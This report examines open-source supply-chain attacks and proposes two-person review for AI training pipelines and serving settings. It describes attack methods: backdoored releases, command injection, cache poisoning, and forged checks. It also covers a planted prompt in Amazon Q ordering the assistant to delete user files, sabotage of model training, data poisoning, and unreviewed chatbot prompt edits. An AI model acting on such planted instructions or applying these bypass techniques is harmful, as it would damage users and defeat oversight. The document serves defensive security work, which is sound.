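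### XZ Utils: a maintainer who earned trust

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches in October 2021. In 2022 several other accounts, probably controlled by whoever was behind Jia Tan, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan could commit changes and publish releases without anyone's approval.

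In February 2024 Jia Tan added files to the repository that looked like test data but contained a backdoor. The release archive for version 5.6.0, published on February 24, is the bundle of source files that distributions download and compile. It included a malicious build script that was not in the repository. During the build, the script extracted the backdoor and put it into the library. Whoever held a particular private key could then have run commands on affected servers through SSH, a remote login program.

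Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29, 34 days after the backdoored release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but hardly any stable distribution. Distributions reverted to older versions, and Collin published a clean release on May 29.

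If the project had required Collin to approve every commit, he would have seen binary test files that resembled the project's existing ones and that he couldn't have judged by reading. The rule also wouldn't have covered the release archive. Collin later confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the archive, so its signature was valid. An official builder that made the archive from the repository would have left out the script that activated the backdoor. Jia Tan would then have had to commit the script to the repository, where Collin could have read it. Review and a trusted build together would probably have stopped this version of the attack, but neither would have been enough alone.

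Other projects did review Jia Tan's changes and approved them. In November 2021 a maintainer of libarchive, another compression library, merged a change from Jia Tan that replaced a safe way of printing text with a less safe one. The developers undid it in 2024, and nobody has shown that anyone exploited it. In July 2023 the maintainers of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software for flaws, accepted Jia Tan's request to turn off one feature when testing XZ Utils. The backdoor later depended on that feature, so the tests became less likely to find the backdoor. Both changes were small and came with a plausible explanation, like the flawed patches in the Linux experiment.

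### Ultralytics: a clean revision and a poisoned release

In December 2024, attackers put malicious code into version 8.3.41 of the Ultralytics computer vision package without getting a change merged. They opened pull requests whose branch names contained commands, and one of the project's workflows ran them. This let the attackers plant files in the build cache, and the release workflow then built those files into the release. The package mined cryptocurrency on the computers of people who installed it.

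PyPI carried that version for about 12 hours. The maintainers then replaced it with 8.3.42, but they hadn't yet removed the cause, so the new version contained the same malware. It stayed up for about an hour. Two days later the attackers uploaded two more versions directly, using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

An approval rule on main wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the source there was clean. A person approving the release would have seen nothing wrong with the revision. The first two versions had valid attestations, since the project's own pipeline had built them. Those attestations helped PyPI's staff work out which workflow the attackers had used. To prevent the attack, the project needed to keep branch names out of commands, build releases without a shared cache, and revoke the token it no longer used.

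### tj-actions: approved workflows that ran new code

More than 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a pull request changes. On March 14, 2025, attackers pointed its version tags to code that printed a workflow's secrets in the workflow's log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. GitHub took the action down the next day, and the maintainer published a clean version. The security company Endor Labs later found 218 repositories that had leaked secrets.

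The attackers had a token belonging to the project's bot. They had probably obtained it by compromising another action, reviewdog/action-setup, three days earlier. The reviewdog project automatically invited its contributors to join a team with write access. The team had grown to more than 100 people, and an attacker could have compromised the action through any of their accounts.

A rule on the main branch of the tj-actions repository would not have stopped the attackers, because they moved tags. A tag ruleset could have blocked them if the bot wasn't exempt. Approval of workflow files didn't protect the repositories that used the action either, because they referenced it by tag instead of by commit hash.

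Tags remained a weak point a year later. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* found that attackers had moved 76 of the 77 release tags of Trivy's action. In its 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) said it was moving from mutable references toward immutable releases. Zanki (2026) reports in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* that two compromised actions came back online in September 2026 with their malicious tags still in place, exposing thousands of repositories.

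### Amazon Q: an unapproved prompt in a shipped tool

The VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, had almost a million installs. On July 13, 2025, an outsider committed a prompt to the extension's public repository. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon released it to customers four days later in version 1.84.0.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that code in a pull request could read a token with excessive permissions from the memory of its build service. The attacker used the token to commit directly, and the release process automatically included the commit. AWS announced the problem on July 23, after outside researchers reported it. It replaced the credentials, removed the prompt and released version 1.85. A syntax error had prevented the prompt from running.

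Required approval would almost certainly have stopped this attack if the rule had also applied to the build service's token. The prompt was in plain English, so a reviewer wouldn't have needed special skill to object to it.

### Shai-Hulud: releases with no change to review

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. Researchers noticed within about a day, but by CISA's count more than 500 packages were already affected. A second version in November infected several hundred more and posted stolen secrets in over 25,000 public repositories.

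An approval rule can't stop this kind of attack, because the source repository never changes. A company could require five approvals on main while an engineer's laptop held a token that could publish anything. The count of identities that can act alone therefore has to include everyone with a publishing token. After the first outbreak, GitHub announced that npm would cut the lifetime of such tokens to seven days and require two-factor authentication for manual publishing.

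If npm accepts releases only from a project's pipeline, attackers have to take over the pipeline. Attackers had already done this at the analytics company PostHog in November 2025, through a workflow that assigned reviewers to pull requests. In May 2026 a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, published 639 malicious package versions with valid provenance, according to VentureBeat. A check that only verified signatures would have accepted all of them. A stricter check would also require evidence that two people had approved the source revision, but a poisoned cache like the one at Ultralytics could still defeat it.

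Waiting before installing new versions can help. According to Ose and Steindler, Dependabot now waits three days by default before it proposes a new release. That delay would have kept the first poisoned Ultralytics version out of projects that relied on Dependabot for updates. It would not have helped with XZ Utils, and it works only if somebody else finds the malware before the wait ends.

### Workflows planted from hijacked accounts

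In the simplest attacks, someone uses a stolen account to add a workflow that sends the repository's secrets to the attacker. The first large campaign of this kind, GhostAction, became public in September 2025 after hitting 817 repositories. GitGuardian reported that the malicious commit in one of them, the Python project FastUUID, went unnoticed for three days before the project's owner reverted it.

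The campaigns became larger in 2026. On May 18 the Megalodon campaign added malicious workflows to more than 5,500 repositories within six hours, and the security company StepSecurity found that it targeted those with weak branch protection. In June someone took over the account of a co-founder of Pythagora, which makes the AI coding tool GPT-pilot, and replaced the entire history of the tool's main branch. *Pythagora-io/GPT-pilot Compromised* notes that the branch had no protection rules. A user reported the attack in a public post, which disappeared within about half an hour, probably because the attacker deleted it using the stolen account. Requiring one approval would have blocked the push, unless the co-founder's account could also change those rules.

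### The campaigns of October and November 2026

GhostAction returned at the end of August 2026. On October 8, the account of Takashi Kitao, who wrote the game engine pyxel, pushed a workflow disguised as a security audit to 27 repositories. Eight hours later, Henry Wu's account pushed the same workflow to 318 more repositories in 16 minutes.

Reports of the size of this wave differ by a factor of a hundred. The headline figure in Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) fits the 345 repositories reached through those two accounts. But The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports that Socket also identified more than 500 accounts that had committed the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories since October 7. The larger figure is therefore the better one for the whole wave, but it counts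 repositories that received the workflow, and nobody appears to have published how many ran it.

The second campaign, wfx-loot, began on November 10. The attacker opened a harmless pull request to test whether a stolen token could write to a repository, then pushed a secret-stealing script to some of the repositories that passed. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) shows that the published figures measure different stages.

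| Stage | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that opened a test pull request | 4,837 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received a test | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received malicious commits on their default branch | 8,093 | SafeDep |
| Repositories where the script ran | At least 1,806 | Aikido |

The two security companies searched over slightly different periods, and both could see only public repositories. Bailey (2026) reports in *wfx-loot* that Aikido later raised the last figure to 1,835. The figure to compare with GhostAction's "tens of thousands" is 8,093, since both count planted code. By that measure GhostAction was probably the larger campaign, although it used far fewer accounts.

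A third campaign, Gheist, ran at the same time. *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Wiz, another security company, found more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had planted from over 850 accounts since mid-September.

The campaigns overlap, but they probably have different operators. Accounts that GhostAction had hit in October were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot. In over 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the script inside GhostAction's leftover workflow files. Zorz's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Aikido still thinks different people are responsible. IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026) reports that Wiz also considers Gheist separate from GhostAction. A shared supply of stolen tokens would explain the overlap, as would owners removing the first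 malicious workflow without revoking the token used to push it.

### What branch protection did in the 2026 campaigns

Requiring a second person's approval was barely an option for most of the repositories in the wfx-loot campaign. The accounts the attacker used owned 51,333 of the 61,764 tested repositories (83%), and many of those are presumably personal projects with one developer. Even if the developer had set up an approval rule, a token with enough permissions could have removed it.

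In shared repositories, an approval rule would have blocked a direct push to main unless the account was exempt. Bailey reports that some of the hijacked accounts were exempt because they belonged to bots that their owners had allowed to bypass branch protection. The script also forged passing status checks to get around rules that required tests.

StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* found 173 test pull requests made with stolen tokens that GitHub had issued to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company, but no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. A company that counts the identities able to act alone should therefore include every app its engineers have connected to their accounts.

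A rule on main doesn't affect a workflow on another branch. Gheist used new branches throughout, and wfx-loot used them in some repositories. GhostAction committed to default branches, including an Uber project's, but its workflow would have run from any branch. Binding secrets to main, or requiring approval before a job receives them, would have protected them in all three campaigns, as long as nobody could push to main without a second person's approval.

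GitHub had introduced another defense on July 28, 2026. When it identifies a workflow run in a public repository as potentially malicious, it now holds the run until someone with write access approves it in a logged-in web session (GitHub, 2026). A stolen token is not enough to give that approval. The hold stopped every public Gheist run that Wiz examined. It did not stop the GhostAction runs described in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026), or wfx-loot in at least 1,806 repositories. The wfx-loot attacker usually added the script to an existing workflow, which may have been harder to recognize than a new file.

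GitHub's announcement also doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the author, so a thief with full control of an account might be able to approve the run. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, where Wiz saw Gheist's workflows finish and where AI developers keep most of their code.

Aikido and StepSecurity had published warnings about wfx-loot by November 12, two days after it began. About 90% of the test pull requests were still open that day, so most owners had probably not noticed. Because the attacker usually reverted the malicious commit within minutes and deleted the record of the run, someone looking only at the current files would find nothing wrong.

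The script also tried to change cloud settings so that any AWS account could take on the victim's role, and so that workflows in the compromised repository could keep signing in to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Replacing the stolen secrets does not reverse any such changes, so an owner has to find and remove them separately. For the weight-loading service, such a change would undo the restriction that lets only jobs from main deploy.

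### The cases in three groups

The table separates cases where no second person had to approve the change, cases where attackers bypassed review, and cases where a reviewer approved it. AWS didn't say whether the Amazon Q repository normally required approval, so its placement is a judgment.

| Group | Case | Would a required approval on main have stopped it? | What else was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
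| Review absent | XZ Utils releases, 2024 | Not alone | An official builder for release archives |
| Review absent | Megalodon and GPT-pilot, 2026 | Probably | No way for one account to remove the rule |
| Review absent | GhostAction, 2025 and 2026 | On main only | Secrets bound to main |
| Review absent | wfx-loot in personal repositories, 2026 | Only with a second maintainer | Short-lived tokens |
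| Review bypassed | Ultralytics, 2024 | No | Release builds without a shared cache, and old tokens revoked |
| Review bypassed | tj-actions, 2025 | No | Protected tags, and hashes in users' workflows |
| Review bypassed | Amazon Q, 2025 | Yes, if the token was not exempt | A build token that can't write to the repository |
| Review bypassed | Shai-Hulud, 2025 and 2026 | No | No publishing tokens on laptops, and isolated release jobs |
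| Review bypassed | Gheist, 2026 | No | Secrets bound to main |
| Review bypassed | wfx-loot through exempt bots, 2026 | Yes, without the exemption | Checks accepted only from a named app |
| Review passed | Jia Tan's changes to libarchive and OSS-Fuzz, 2021 and 2023 | No, because reviewers approved them | Reviewers who ask what a change makes possible |

These groups can't be used to estimate how often review works. When a reviewer rejects a malicious change, the attempt rarely becomes news, so review's successes are mostly missing. Its failures are probably missing too, because a single malicious change that a colleague approved looks like any other approved change. Freund found the XZ backdoor only because it was slow, and researchers found the 2026 campaigns by searching for thousands of identical pull requests and commits.

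The cases also come almost entirely from public repositories, and even there, Wiz researchers McCarthy and Cohen (2025) called the analysis of GitHub data "overlooked and understudied". Many of the reports come from companies that sell protection against this kind of attack. Nearly all the attackers were outsiders who wanted credentials or money from as many victims as possible. An employee who wanted to copy one set of model weights would have no reason to open 61,764 pull requests, and the employer might never disclose the theft.

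## Reviewed pipelines for training code and data, 2024 to 2026

Google's deploy-time check normally keeps unreviewed programs out of production, but Google exempts some of the code that produces AI models. In its May 2024 account of the check, Google wrote that iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis "do not lend themselves well to human code reviews before deployment". Google says it has alternative controls for these cases but doesn't describe them in the account.

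An AI developer would take a large risk by copying this exception. The weight-loading service in the earlier examples only reads a model's weights, whereas training code determines what the weights are. Someone who can change that code on their own could damage the next model or give it a hidden behavior. A deploy-time check would then accept the result as the official model.

### Why researchers don't wait for a reviewer

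*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a NIST guide (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), describes model development as "still much more of an art than an exact science". A researcher may start a dozen short runs a day, each with slightly different code, and discard most of them. If 40 researchers each start 15 runs a day and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each run, the reviews take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 12 people, mostly spent on code that nobody uses again.

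Researchers' tools also give a reviewer little to approve. Many researchers write code in notebooks, which mix code with its results and let them run the pieces in any order. The saved notebook may therefore not match what ran. They also start jobs from personal branches that never merge, and they often type in settings at launch, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

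The data is too large to read as a diff, because a new filter can add or remove millions of documents. At ten seconds per document, one person would need about 350 working days to look through one million.

Approval rules are also rare in academic research code. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) examined 3,248 public repositories. Only 15.1% required a reviewer's approval before a merge, and 69.6% scored zero for branch protection. This is weak evidence about AI developers' internal code, although many of their researchers presumably learned their working habits on similar projects.

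### What determines a trained model

Six inputs largely determine what a training run produces. One is the starting checkpoint, the saved weights from which the run continues. Another is reward or grading code, which scores the model's answers so that the model learns to produce higher-scoring ones.

| Input | What a reviewer can inspect | Evidence that ties it to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The diff, as for any other code | The revision's hash |
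| Launch parameters | A short file of values, compared with the previous run | The hash of that file |
| Data and filters | The filter's code, counts of documents added and removed, and a sample | A list with the hash of every data file |
| Reward or grading code | The code and some graded answers, or only the answers if the grader is itself a model | The revision's hash, and the hash of any grading model |
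| Starting checkpoint | Its origin and test scores, since nobody can judge the numbers by reading them | The hash of the weights, and the record of the run that made them |
| Software environment | The list of packages and versions | The hash of the container image, and its build provenance |

The software environment is easy to overlook. Hegewald and Beyer describe an attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. People who installed a test version in the last week of December 2022 also received a malicious package that collected sensitive information from their machines. The attacker had replaced one of PyTorch's dependencies without changing PyTorch's own source.

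The hashes are useful only if a trustworthy program records them. Many teams log their runs in experiment trackers, but *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that these tools typically provide unauthenticated records. A researcher who wanted to hide a change could presumably log one value and run the job with another. It is safer for the system that starts the job to compute the hashes and sign the record itself.

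Even a complete record is hard to check by repeating the run. Large training runs split their calculations across many chips, which may combine results in a different order each time, so two runs with identical inputs often end with slightly different weights. Building the program twice and comparing hashes, the strongest remedy for an attack like the one on SolarWinds, therefore usually won't work for training. A company can repeat part of a run and check that the results are close, but the effect of a subtle change could be smaller than the normal variation between runs.

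### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model. It confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumors had spread on Chinese social media (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The company said the incident had not affected its commercial projects, online operations or large language models. It also said that online posts had exaggerated in claiming that the intern disrupted training on more than 8,000 advanced chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars.

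In an internal notice that November, ByteDance said the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its resources and had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training jobs, according to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

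A Beijing court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) attributes this report to Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling. The court rejected ByteDance's larger claim and its demand for an apology, and the company's appeal was pending in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how much the intern did. In an interview that month, he said he had used a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs, about five times in ten days. He denied touching anyone else's experiments. Former colleagues responded with their own account, in which the interference lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarizes their allegations, including that he:

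- added noise to the weights of a text encoder, a model that converts text into numbers, which one project used in training
- altered the optimizer, the code that updates the weights, so that training made the model worse
- made the order of the training data depend on the time of day, so that colleagues couldn't reproduce failures
- left a back door on a shared disk for running commands remotely.

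The colleagues say they found the cause by chance on July 30, when they noticed altered PyTorch code in a container on one machine. They say the login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owner had logged in, and that the intern had joined the meetings where the team tried to work out what was wrong.

No reported court finding confirms these allegations. They still deserve some weight, because Huxiu reports that five people made them under their own names, and iFeng found that two of the witnesses were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. The company's shorter account is the best established, since its central claim, that the intern interfered with training jobs, matches what he admits.

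If the colleagues are right, a required approval on the main branch probably would not have prevented the alleged changes, because they were made to files on machines and shared storage. The team assumed that people who shared machines would leave each other's files alone. A safer system would check the hashes of the container image and weights before starting each job, and would give each project its own service identity. Separate identities would help even if the intern's version is correct, because they would have prevented him from stopping another project's jobs. They would not protect two people on the same project from each other, so the system would also need to limit who can stop or modify each job.

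In August 2026, ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported that a court had sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. The court also ordered the engineer to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan.

### Two zones for training

An AI developer could divide training into two zones, much as Google sets lighter rules for services that can't access sensitive data. Researchers could run unreviewed experiments in one zone, because nothing there could change a production model. In the other, a program called the launcher would start production runs only from inputs that two people had approved.

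| | Experiment | Production run |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any researcher | The launcher, after two people agree to a run file |
| Code | Any branch or notebook | A reviewed revision on main |
| Parameters | Whatever the researcher types | Values in the reviewed run file |
| Data | Approved research datasets, read-only | Datasets that the run file lists by hash |
| Weights it can read | Small or public models | The checkpoint that the run file lists by hash |
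| Where it can save results | The project's own storage | The production checkpoint store |
| Who can log in to the machine | Members of the project | Nobody, except in an emergency |

The storage permissions matter most. Suppose 60 of the company's 200 engineers can write to the folder that holds production checkpoints. Any of them could replace the next model without changing any code, so a strict branch rule would do little to stop them. If only the launcher's identity can write there, those 60 engineers can no longer do this alone. Storage administrators still can, as can anyone able to alter the launcher or use its identity. The company should therefore protect the launcher as carefully as the system that builds its software.

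Experiments should also run on separate machines from production runs, as Google's least protected workloads do.

Research on the company's most capable model is harder to fit into this design. Researchers who fine-tune that model or study its internal workings need its weights, and they may want to change their code several times an hour. Some can develop a method on a smaller model first. Others could use a reviewed service that performs a fixed set of operations on the weights and returns the results, so that experimental code never reads the weights. For projects that neither arrangement suits, the company has to review the code before each job or accept that a researcher acting alone can access the weights.

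Production training runs can last for weeks and may fail at night. The launcher can restart a run automatically from the last checkpoint if the inputs stay the same. Lowering the learning rate or skipping a batch of data changes the model, so a second person should approve either step. An emergency exception to this rule is more tolerable than one for a service that can leak weights, because the company can return to a checkpoint saved before the change. Returning to that checkpoint is much less useful once the company has released the model.

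### One data filter from notebook to production

Suppose Dana, a researcher at the company, wants to remove repetitive web pages from a dataset of 400 million documents. Her change would go through these steps:

1. Dana writes a filter in a notebook and tries it on 4 million documents in the experiment zone. It removes about 80,000 of them, and a small model trained on the rest gets better test scores.
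2. She moves the filter into an ordinary source file, puts its threshold in a parameter file and opens a pull request. A test job runs the filter on the whole dataset. It reports how many documents the filter would remove from each website, and shows 400 of them at random. The code that writes the report comes from main, so Dana can't alter it in the same pull request.
3. Ben reads the code, the counts and the sample, then approves. The code host merges the change.
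4. A production data job checks the original dataset's hash and runs the merged filter on it. The job signs a record with the hashes of the original dataset, the filter's revision, the parameter file and the new dataset.
5. Dana opens a second pull request, which puts the new dataset's hash in the run file. Cleo checks it against the signed record, confirms that about 392 million documents remain, and approves.
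6. The launcher checks every item in the run file and starts training. It signs a record that links those items to the hash of each checkpoint it saves.
7. The weight-loading service refuses any checkpoint that lacks a valid record from the launcher.

Only Dana's code and threshold move from the experiment to production, because unreviewed code produced her filtered sample and small model. The company has to run the filter again, which takes some computing time but also tests her result. If the improvement disappears, it may have been luck, or the clean version of the filter may differ from the one she ran in the notebook.

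If an experiment took a month on thousands of chips, repeating it may be too expensive, and the company may want to keep its checkpoint. Two people could then review the code, parameters and data afterward, provided that the experiment zone saved a trustworthy copy of all three. For this reason, Google's weakest policy other than no check at all, which requires code to be auditable, would be a sensible minimum for experiments. But a later review can't establish that nobody altered the running job from a shell, so the company should treat promoting the checkpoint as an exception and record it.

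Ben would probably notice if the filter removed nearly every page from one large website, but he could miss a smaller fault. Suppose the filter removes 8 million documents, including 8,000 that it singles out for their subject. A random sample of 400 removed documents has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.999^400) of including at least one of the 8,000, and a single such document might not look suspicious. Reading the code is more reliable here, because a rule that singles out a subject should be visible. If the filter is a trained model, Ben can't read its rule and has to test it on documents chosen for the purpose.

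### NIST's guide to AI model development

In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, as a supplement to its general guidance on secure software development. It covers collecting data and training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, but not deploying or operating AI systems. It is voluntary for private companies. SP 800-218A recommends that secure code storage also protect models, weights, pipelines and reward models, while most approval rules cover only source code.

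In the guide, Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary software controls don't cover everything in training. A company can track versions of the code that defines a model, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. They note limits in tracking every aspect of how a company collected, processed and trained on its data. They advise companies to apply secure practices as far as possible and to document what those practices don't cover.

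For the 200-engineer company, that list should include research on its most capable model and any checkpoint it promoted without repeating the run. Such a list is more useful than a general claim of following the guide, which describes itself as a starting point and not a checklist.

### Signed models and records of their origin

OpenSSF's Model Signing project lets a developer sign a model's files so that users can check that they are authentic and haven't been altered since. The signature would expose a replaced checkpoint, unless whoever replaced it could also sign. A model trained on the wrong dataset can still have a valid signature, and according to Spoczynski and colleagues, the project needs additional mechanisms to record a model's lineage, meaning the data and steps that produced it.

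Three researchers at Intel Labs designed Atlas to provide that lineage. Every step that changes data or a model produces an authenticated record. A verifier compares the chain of records with the expected steps and can detect an omitted step or an unauthorized operator. If someone replaced Dana's dataset after the filter ran, the hash recorded by the training step wouldn't match the one from the filtering step.

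Atlas also uses trusted hardware, which isolates a running program from other software on the machine and can prove which program is running. This matters most to a company that rents its computers, because the provider's staff could otherwise interfere with training. It would also help against a developer's own administrators, but the design does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that exploit side effects such as timing.

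Spoczynski and colleagues cite Chrapek and others, who found that this isolation slowed fine-tuning of models such as Llama 2 by less than 10% in two kinds of trusted environment from Intel. That would add less than three days to a 30-day run, which may be acceptable for a production model. But the figure is a poor guide to the largest training runs, because Intel's environments protect programs on ordinary processors and those runs do most of their work on thousands of specialized chips. Atlas's own two case studies involved fine-tuning BERT and a bge-reranker, which are small models by current standards.

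Pinning a dataset to its hash takes much less computation. If Dana's 400 million documents average 5 kilobytes, the dataset is 2 terabytes. A machine that processes one gigabyte per second can hash it in about 33 minutes, and several machines can share the work. A company therefore has little reason to wait for trusted hardware before adopting this control.

None of these records shows whether the data is safe. Suppose an attacker put 1,000 harmful pages on public websites before the company collected its data, and all of them are among the 392 million documents that remain. The company's signatures would be valid and every hash would match, because nobody altered the dataset after collection. A reviewer who read 400 random documents would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the harmful pages, and might not recognize one. Lineage records would later let the company find every model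 trained on those pages. To prevent the damage, the company would need automated searches for suspicious documents and tests of the trained model's behavior, and both can miss an attack nobody thought to look for.

### What AI developers have disclosed

Anthropic said in February 2026 that humans review most of its model development code but only some of its research code. Like the two zones, this arrangement applies stricter review to the code closest to the production model. Anthropic did not say whether launch parameters and datasets receive the same review, or whether production runs without approval are automatically blocked.

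Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of AI agents that also checks nearly every pull request at the company, and Anthropic says its merges per day have grown more than tenfold. Neither figure would count jobs that researchers start from personal branches, because those jobs need no pull request. A better measure for training would be the share of production runs whose code, parameters and data two people had approved. Neither Google's account of its exception nor Anthropic's statement about human review includes that share.

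## Review of prompts and serving configurations at AI developers, 2025 and 2026

Even if two people approved every input to a checkpoint, the deployed model's behavior can change from one day to the next with the same weights and program, because it also depends on the serving configuration. Companies often keep this configuration in a database that the running program rereads every few seconds. When someone edits a value on an internal web page, the change takes effect without a merge, a build or a deployment, so it bypasses both the branch rule and the deploy-time check.

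| Setting | What one edit can do |
|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation | Make the model raise or avoid a subject |
| Routing rules, which choose the model that answers | Send users to a weaker or untested model |
| Safety-filter threshold | Let through requests that the filter used to block |
| Feature flag, a switch for part of the program | Start unfinished code or stop logging |
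| Sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words | Make answers more erratic |
| Tool permissions | Let the model run commands without asking the user |

Anthropic has described accidents of this kind. In August 2025, a routing error affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to shorten its answers. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent worse at coding, and the company removed it four days later. A second reviewer would probably have approved the instruction, because its wording looks harmless. Anthropic's tests also missed the problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that they were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and that employees were using different builds from customers. Anthropic promised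 broader tests for every system prompt change, gradual rollouts, and better version records.

### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had thought the change would help, Musk had no part in it, and xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

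Babuschkin blamed the employee, who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also argued that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt. This defense is weak because users read the line only after it had taken effect, and a new employee's grasp of the culture would have mattered much less if changes to the prompt had required a second person's approval.

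At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* cites examples such as questions about a baseball player's salary and the changing name of HBO's streaming service.

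xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, called the edit unauthorized and said that someone had circumvented the company's code review process for prompt changes. xAI promised additional checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

xAI didn't name the person who got around the review or explain how they did it. The review process may have been an unenforced policy or an enforced rule with an exemption. Either way, three months after the first incident, at least one identity could change what Grok told the public without review.

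A third incident, in July, had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the bot's posts containing Nazi references to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, which added outdated instructions to the prompt and was active for 16 hours. xAI did not say anyone had skipped a review. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that a line xAI blamed for the behavior was missing from the history of its published prompts. Someone who reviewed only the prompt file could therefore have approved it without seeing the text the model received.

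Willison also pointed out that xAI published its prompts by hand, and recommended updating the public copy automatically with each deployment. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regular releases, and found that Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier systems. As of September 2026, xAI had not updated the repository since November 18, 2025. The company is much more likely to have stopped publishing its prompts than to have stopped changing them.

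### Configuration treated as data

CrowdStrike used different release processes for the code and configuration of Falcon, its security program for customers' computers. It tested new versions automatically and manually, then released them to its own staff, and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of files that specified which suspicious behavior the program should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

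On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the company's program read a 21st input when it had only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program had never needed to read it. The automated checker passed the new file because the checker also expected 21 inputs. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

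A second person reading the file would probably have missed the mistake, because the mismatch was in the program. A staged release would have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike later added one. The outage is still relevant to two-party review because the label "data" determined which checks applied. An employee who wanted to change a program's behavior unnoticed would also look for a way to do it through a file labeled as data.

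Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, discovered the same gap after outages in November and December 2025. Its software releases had to pass several gates, but configuration changes reached its whole network within seconds. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company concluded that such speed was "rarely necessary" and promised to treat configuration like code. By May 2026, it had built a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear.

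### A design for reviewed settings

Gradual release limits the harm from a bad setting, but one person can still choose the setting. An AI developer could require a second person as follows:

1. **Store settings as source.** Prompts, thresholds, routing rules and permissions are files on a protected branch, with code owners who understand them.
2. **Assemble the result before review.** A build job combines the files into one bundle, with the complete prompt and every value the servers will use. The reviewer sees how the new bundle differs from the current one.
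3. **Approve the exact bundle.** The approval names the bundle's hash.
4. **Sign it.** A signing service confirms that someone other than the author approved that hash. It then signs the hash together with the name of the service and a version number.
5. **Check it on the server.** The program loads a bundle only if the signature is valid, the service name matches and the version is newer than the current one. Otherwise it keeps its current settings.
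6. **Release it in stages.** Employees get the new bundle first, then 1% of users, then everyone.
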